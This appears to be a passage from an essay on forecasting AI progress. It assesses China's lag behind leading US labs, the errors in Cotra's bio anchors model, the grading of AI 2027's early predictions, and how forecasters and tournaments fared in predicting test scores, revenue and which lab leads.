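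Some of these disagreements should soon become easier to settle. *China to match Anthropic's top AI model in 2026* (Shen, 2026) reports a June prediction by the founder of Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) that China would match Claude Fable 5 by the end of 2026. Scaling01's trend for Chinese models reaches Mythos Preview's estimated score in March 2027, with a 90% range from late December 2026 to mid-June 2027. That score is about a point higher than Fable 5's. March 2027 would be 11 months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, about twice Kimi K3's backward-looking lag. A match in December would favour those who expect the lead to shrink, especially if it held up on private tests. No match by July 2027 would suggest that the lead is growing.

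The restrictions on chips and distillation are a test of what keeps followers close. If China's lag stays near seven months through 2027, published ideas and its labs' own research were probably enough for them to keep up. If the lag grows well beyond nine months, chips or distillation mattered a great deal, but it will be hard to tell which because both restrictions tightened within a few weeks of each other.

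If China's lag stays at seven months while time horizons double faster, the capability gap will keep growing, as Bostrom's argument requires. If the lag shrinks in step with the doubling time, followers will stay about as close in ability as before, and Kokotajlo was right to withdraw the argument. A single company could dominate only if it also stayed in first place, at least among the models that labs use internally. The public rankings showed no sign of a lasting leader in the autumn of 2026, and only people with access to the unreleased models could check whether there was one among those.

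## How forecasts of pace and of leaders have turned out

Transformative AI hasn't arrived, so nobody can yet score a forecast of its date. But forecasters usually also predict things that come sooner, such as test scores, revenue and growth in computing power, and the dates for many of those predictions have passed. Predictions about who will lead are rarer, and few are precise enough to score.

### Bio anchors after six years

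Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast, known as "bio anchors", is a good test of forecasting from inputs because six years of data now exist to compare it with. *Biological Anchors* explains the method, which has five steps:

1. Estimate how many calculations the human brain does.
2. Estimate how many calculations it would take, with the algorithms of 2020, to train a neural network that does as much as the brain. The answer depends on whether the AI has to plan seconds, weeks or years ahead.
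3. Lower that figure each year to allow for better algorithms.
4. Project how many calculations a developer could afford each year, from the price of computing, the size of the economy and the share of it that goes to AI.
5. Find the year when developers can afford enough.

For step 2, Cotra took a weighted average of several "anchors", the strangest of which was the number of calculations that all animals' brains had done during evolution. Her median date was about 2050.

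Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares her assumptions with later measurements, using a 2025 report card by John Crox. Cotra and Tom Davidson, who extended her model, expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year. It grew 10.7-fold. To see which assumption did the damage, suppose that transformative AI needs a trillion times the effective compute of GPT-3, the leading model of 2020, and that growth rates stay constant. (Cotra's own calculation was more complicated, and the figures here are rounded.)

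| Growth rates used | Computing power, per year | Algorithms, per year | Effective compute, per year | Years needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's and Davidson's | 2.8× | 1.3× | 3.6× | 22 |
| Computing power corrected | 3.6× | 1.3× | 4.7× | 18 |
| Algorithms corrected | 2.8× | 3.0× | 8.3× | 13 |
| Both corrected | 3.6× | 3.0× | 10.7× | 12 |

Most of the ten-year error in Cotra's forecast comes from underestimating progress in algorithms. She assumed that better algorithms would make computing power about 30% more effective each year, but the measured figure was about 200%. She was close on spending and chip prices, so she more or less predicted the boom in data centers.

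Cotra's main source on algorithmic progress was a study by Hernandez and Brown. They found that the computing power needed to match AlexNet, the image-recognition network from 2012, had halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, partly because researchers can't directly optimize for something nobody has built. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks, where researchers haven't yet used up the easy gains. Even without Cotra's adjustment, halving every 16 months would have meant efficiency gains of only 68% a year. Cotra had warned that she spent less time on her estimate of algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model.

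Alexander concludes that the method was sound and that one bad input made the result wrong. With the measured growth rates, Davidson's version gives a date of 2030, which Alexander says matches current expectations. This match is weak support for the method, because it compares one forecast with other forecasts, some of which come from similar models.

*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that the method was bad. Rough estimates work when each guess is off by a modest factor. If someone multiplies five guesses, each too high or too low by a factor of two, the errors partly cancel and the answer is typically off by a factor of about five. But one guess with no connection to reality ruins the answer, and averaging several such guesses doesn't help. The essay's main example is the evolution anchor, where more than 90% of the computation counted comes from nematodes, tiny worms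 whose calculations had no bearing on how humans evolved. Alexander thinks this hardly matters, since the highest and lowest anchors cancel out and an estimate based on the brain alone gives almost the same date. That defends the date better than the method, because nobody had a reason to expect the anchors to cancel.

A commenter, David Schneider-Joseph, found another problem, which Alexander passed on in *Open Thread 422*. Cotra's forecast relied on an estimate that the algorithms of 2020 fell short of the brain by a factor of about 300, which she based partly on comparing dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of these comparisons would have given much the same answer in 2000 or 2040, even though Cotra herself assumed that algorithms improve by 30% a year, or about 190-fold in 20 years. An error of that size would move the date by about four years at her growth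 rates, so the flaw is real but smaller than the error about algorithmic progress.

Cotra also gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median forecast. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, thought her range was too narrow because she used single values for important growth rates. A better study of algorithms would have moved her median without widening her range.

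### *AI 2027* so far

*AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, contains many predictions that can be checked. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, checked the ones for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*. For each quantity, they estimated the pace of real progress relative to the scenario. For example, if a test score took eight months to rise as much as it does in four months of the scenario, the pace would be 50%.

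Their overall figure was about 65%, but it depends on how they averaged. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so they averaged within each category first and then across categories. A plain average of all 15 gives 75%, and the median is 84%. They had a sensible reason to use categories, since they most want to know how capable AI becomes with a given amount of computing power. They also judged that most of the scenario's descriptions of events were on schedule.

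They graded it again in August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and got 70–90%. Some of the change may come from dropping the old predictions about mid-2025 test scores and late-2025 computing power. Their biggest error was about how much the public would care about AI. They calculated that AI would automate coding in mid-2027 if progress continued at 75% of the scenario's pace.

These grades cover only the part of the scenario before AI takes over AI research. A pace of 75% in 2025 and 2026 is good evidence about how fast models were improving then, but it doesn't test the takeoff that the scenario puts in 2027. The authors also graded their own work, but they published their method and the alternative averages, and chose the average that made them look worst.

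### Who underestimated progress

Superforecasters are people with unusually good records of predicting political and economic events. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 participants, some of them superforecasters and some experts in particular fields. When the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had come due. The table shows the probability each group had given to what AI went on to achieve.

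| What AI achieved | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| A gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The superforecasters did clearly worse, but all four results reflect the same improvements in language models, so they are closer to one large miss than to four separate ones.

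On all 38 questions together, the experts and the superforecasters were about equally accurate. Expecting technology to advance quickly helped the experts on AI but hurt them on climate. Both groups expected green technology to advance faster than it did, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the experts had forecast $3.50 and the superforecasters $4.50.

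Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes no change and one that extends the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it didn't beat the trend rule.

Forecasts from 2025 show the same bias, with exceptions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores 421 survey respondents' forecasts for that year. Most respondents were early in their careers and worried about AI, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scores several groups of forecasters, including Todd himself, against 18 months of progress. The table combines results from both. Annualized revenue is the current rate of revenue scaled up to a full year.

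| Question | Who | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, end of 2025 | Survey of 421 | 40% | 40.7% |
| Score on Cybench, a hacking test, end of 2025 | Survey of 421 | 62% | 82% |
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, end of 2025 | Survey of 421 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | Survey of 421 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
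| Score on FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% by September |
| METR's time horizon at 80% reliability, end of 2026 | Most forecasters | 3 hours | Reached in April |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |

Todd ranks superforecasters and the public as the least accurate forecasters of AI progress, with AI experts above them, and thinks the heads of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. Todd says you would have done pretty well by assuming that what the company heads expected in six months would take six to 18 months.

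AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) appears to show a worse record. Of the five famous predictions it had settled by August 2026, only the one about the Olympiad gold medal came true. The predictions by Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI were all wrong. But the site collects the most attention-grabbing predictions, which are more likely than most to be wrong. Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code by 2025. By autumn 2026, it was writing more than 75% of Google DeepMind's production code, so he was too early by a year or more but not absurdly wrong.

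The worst misses were in mathematics. At the end of 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions with a $1 million prize each. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving one, or helping substantially, by 2040. OpenAI released an AI solution to one, the Navier-Stokes problem, in September 2026. Todd had given a 7% chance of AI solving one by the end of 2027. He had expected a larger gap between answering hard questions that already have answers and finding something new.

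Doing well at one-year forecasts doesn't guarantee a good long-range forecast. Cotra came third out of the 421, but she has since been too cautious even at short range. By March 2026, she thought her January forecasts of AI's software skills at the end of the year were much too low (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026).

Forecasters have been less prone to underestimate AI's effects on ordinary life. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, predicted that AI would make radiologists obsolete, and it hasn't. The 421 forecasters expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem at the end of 2025, and about 0.6% did. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania accepts that people who predicted rapid improvement were right, but asks where the growth and the job losses are. Todd and most of the other forecasters he scored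 had correctly expected little effect on growth or jobs by now. AI revenue, however, has grown faster than almost anyone expected. The short definition of transformative AI is about effects, so a forecaster could be right about every test score and still give a date that is much too early.

### Predictions about leaders

State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, ends each edition with about ten predictions and grades them a year later. Of the 69 graded so far, 33 came true, 13 came partly true and 23 failed. The predictions were good on products and company behavior but poor on geopolitics, where only one of four fully came true. Four predictions are too few to conclude much from, because a forecaster with a 53% success rate on every topic, the report's overall rate at the time, would get at most one of four right more than a quarter of the time.

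One recurring mistake was to predict a trend correctly but misjudge which company would lead it. For example, forecasters correctly expected AI to run on phones but wrongly expected Apple to lead in it.

One of the report's two predictions directly about the frontier, made in 2024, was that an open model would beat OpenAI's o1 on a range of reasoning tests. DeepSeek-R1 did so within months, by 0.3 to 0.9 percentage points on three tests, but it scored slightly below the full version of o1 on Epoch AI's broader index.

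The State of AI Report predicted in 2025 that a Chinese lab would take first place on a major leaderboard within a year. According to the last update of its page *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?*, Chinese models had reached the top five on LMArena, a popular ranking of chatbots, but none had taken and held first place. On the Artificial Analysis index, the leaders in autumn 2026 were all American.

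*AI 2027* was more accurate about China than about America. Its estimate of China's lag held up, but it also predicted that the Chinese government would merge the country's AI projects around mid-2026, and its authors saw no sign that this had happened. It predicted that the leading American company would be 3 to 9 months ahead of its domestic rivals, but they estimated the actual lead at 0 to 2 months.

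*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a widely read 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. Of eight major predictions, it finds three on track and only one clearly wrong, which was that open models would fade. In a much less important case, Taylor-Watt, in *AI predictions 2025 report card*, had predicted that Google would strengthen its new lead in AI video. ChatGPT gave that 8 out of 10, noting that rivals had narrowed the gap. (An AI is an odd judge of its maker's competitor.)

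The next table compares these predictions with the simple rule that whoever is ahead stays ahead by about the same margin.

| Prediction | Outcome | Was the simple rule better? |
|---|---|---|
| An open model beats o1 on several reasoning tests | Happened, narrowly | No |
| A Chinese lab takes first place on a major leaderboard | Not on the rankings above | Yes |
| China is about six months behind in mid-2026 | About right | About the same |
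| Open models fade | They stayed about four months behind | Yes |
| Google strengthens its lead in AI video | It stayed in front, but rivals got closer | About the same |

The rule that the current leader stays ahead works well for countries. The United States has stayed ahead on Epoch AI's index since 2023, but a forecaster deserves little credit for predicting that.

The rule works badly for companies. First place on that index changed hands four times between November 2025 and March 2026, and the rule failed each time. A better rule may be that a lab's next big release takes first place for a while. FutureSearch expected Gemini 4 to reach first place for that reason, and a version of Gemini 4 did.

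### Right dates from wrong models

Cotra's biggest error was in an input. Many forecasts from 2025 failed because of the unexpectedly faster progress that began with reasoning models in 2024. Todd says it was unclear in early 2025 whether that pace would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread percentages. On many tests, going from 10% to 20% takes about as much progress as going from 2% to 4%, so scores can rise quickly after a slow start.

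Errors in a forecast's structure are harder to spot because they can look like bad inputs. Cotra multiplied better algorithms and more computing power as separate factors. But Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage over an older design grows as developers scale up. If so, part of the 200% a year came from the growth in computing power, and that part would shrink if the growth slowed. Replacing Cotra's 30% with 200% would fit the recent past but could still give a wrong forecast for a future with fewer new chips.

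A wrong model can also give the right date. In the earlier calculation, a trillionfold increase in effective compute at 10.7-fold a year takes about 12 years. A forecaster who expected growth of only 3.6-fold a year, but thought transformative AI needed a three-millionfold increase, would give the same date. The two forecasts differ by a factor of about 300,000 on the increase needed, and the arrival of transformative AI after 12 years wouldn't show which was right. Measuring effective compute along the way would show that within a year or two.

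The designers of Intelligence Rising sped up their game for teaching purposes, and the made-up pace turned out closer to reality than their real estimate. Alexander reads Yudkowsky as expecting AI before 2050, either because existing methods would pay off quickly or because researchers would find new ones. He thinks this reasoning was basically right, and that existing methods paid off. But *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* counts reasoning models as the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind. It cites the slowdown in training growth: GPT-5 probably used less than about ten times as much computing power as GPT-4, whereas earlier generations had each used about 100 times as much as the last. A commenter replies that letting models think for longer gave about two years of progress almost free, but soon costs more than hiring people, so it can't replace larger training runs for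 long.
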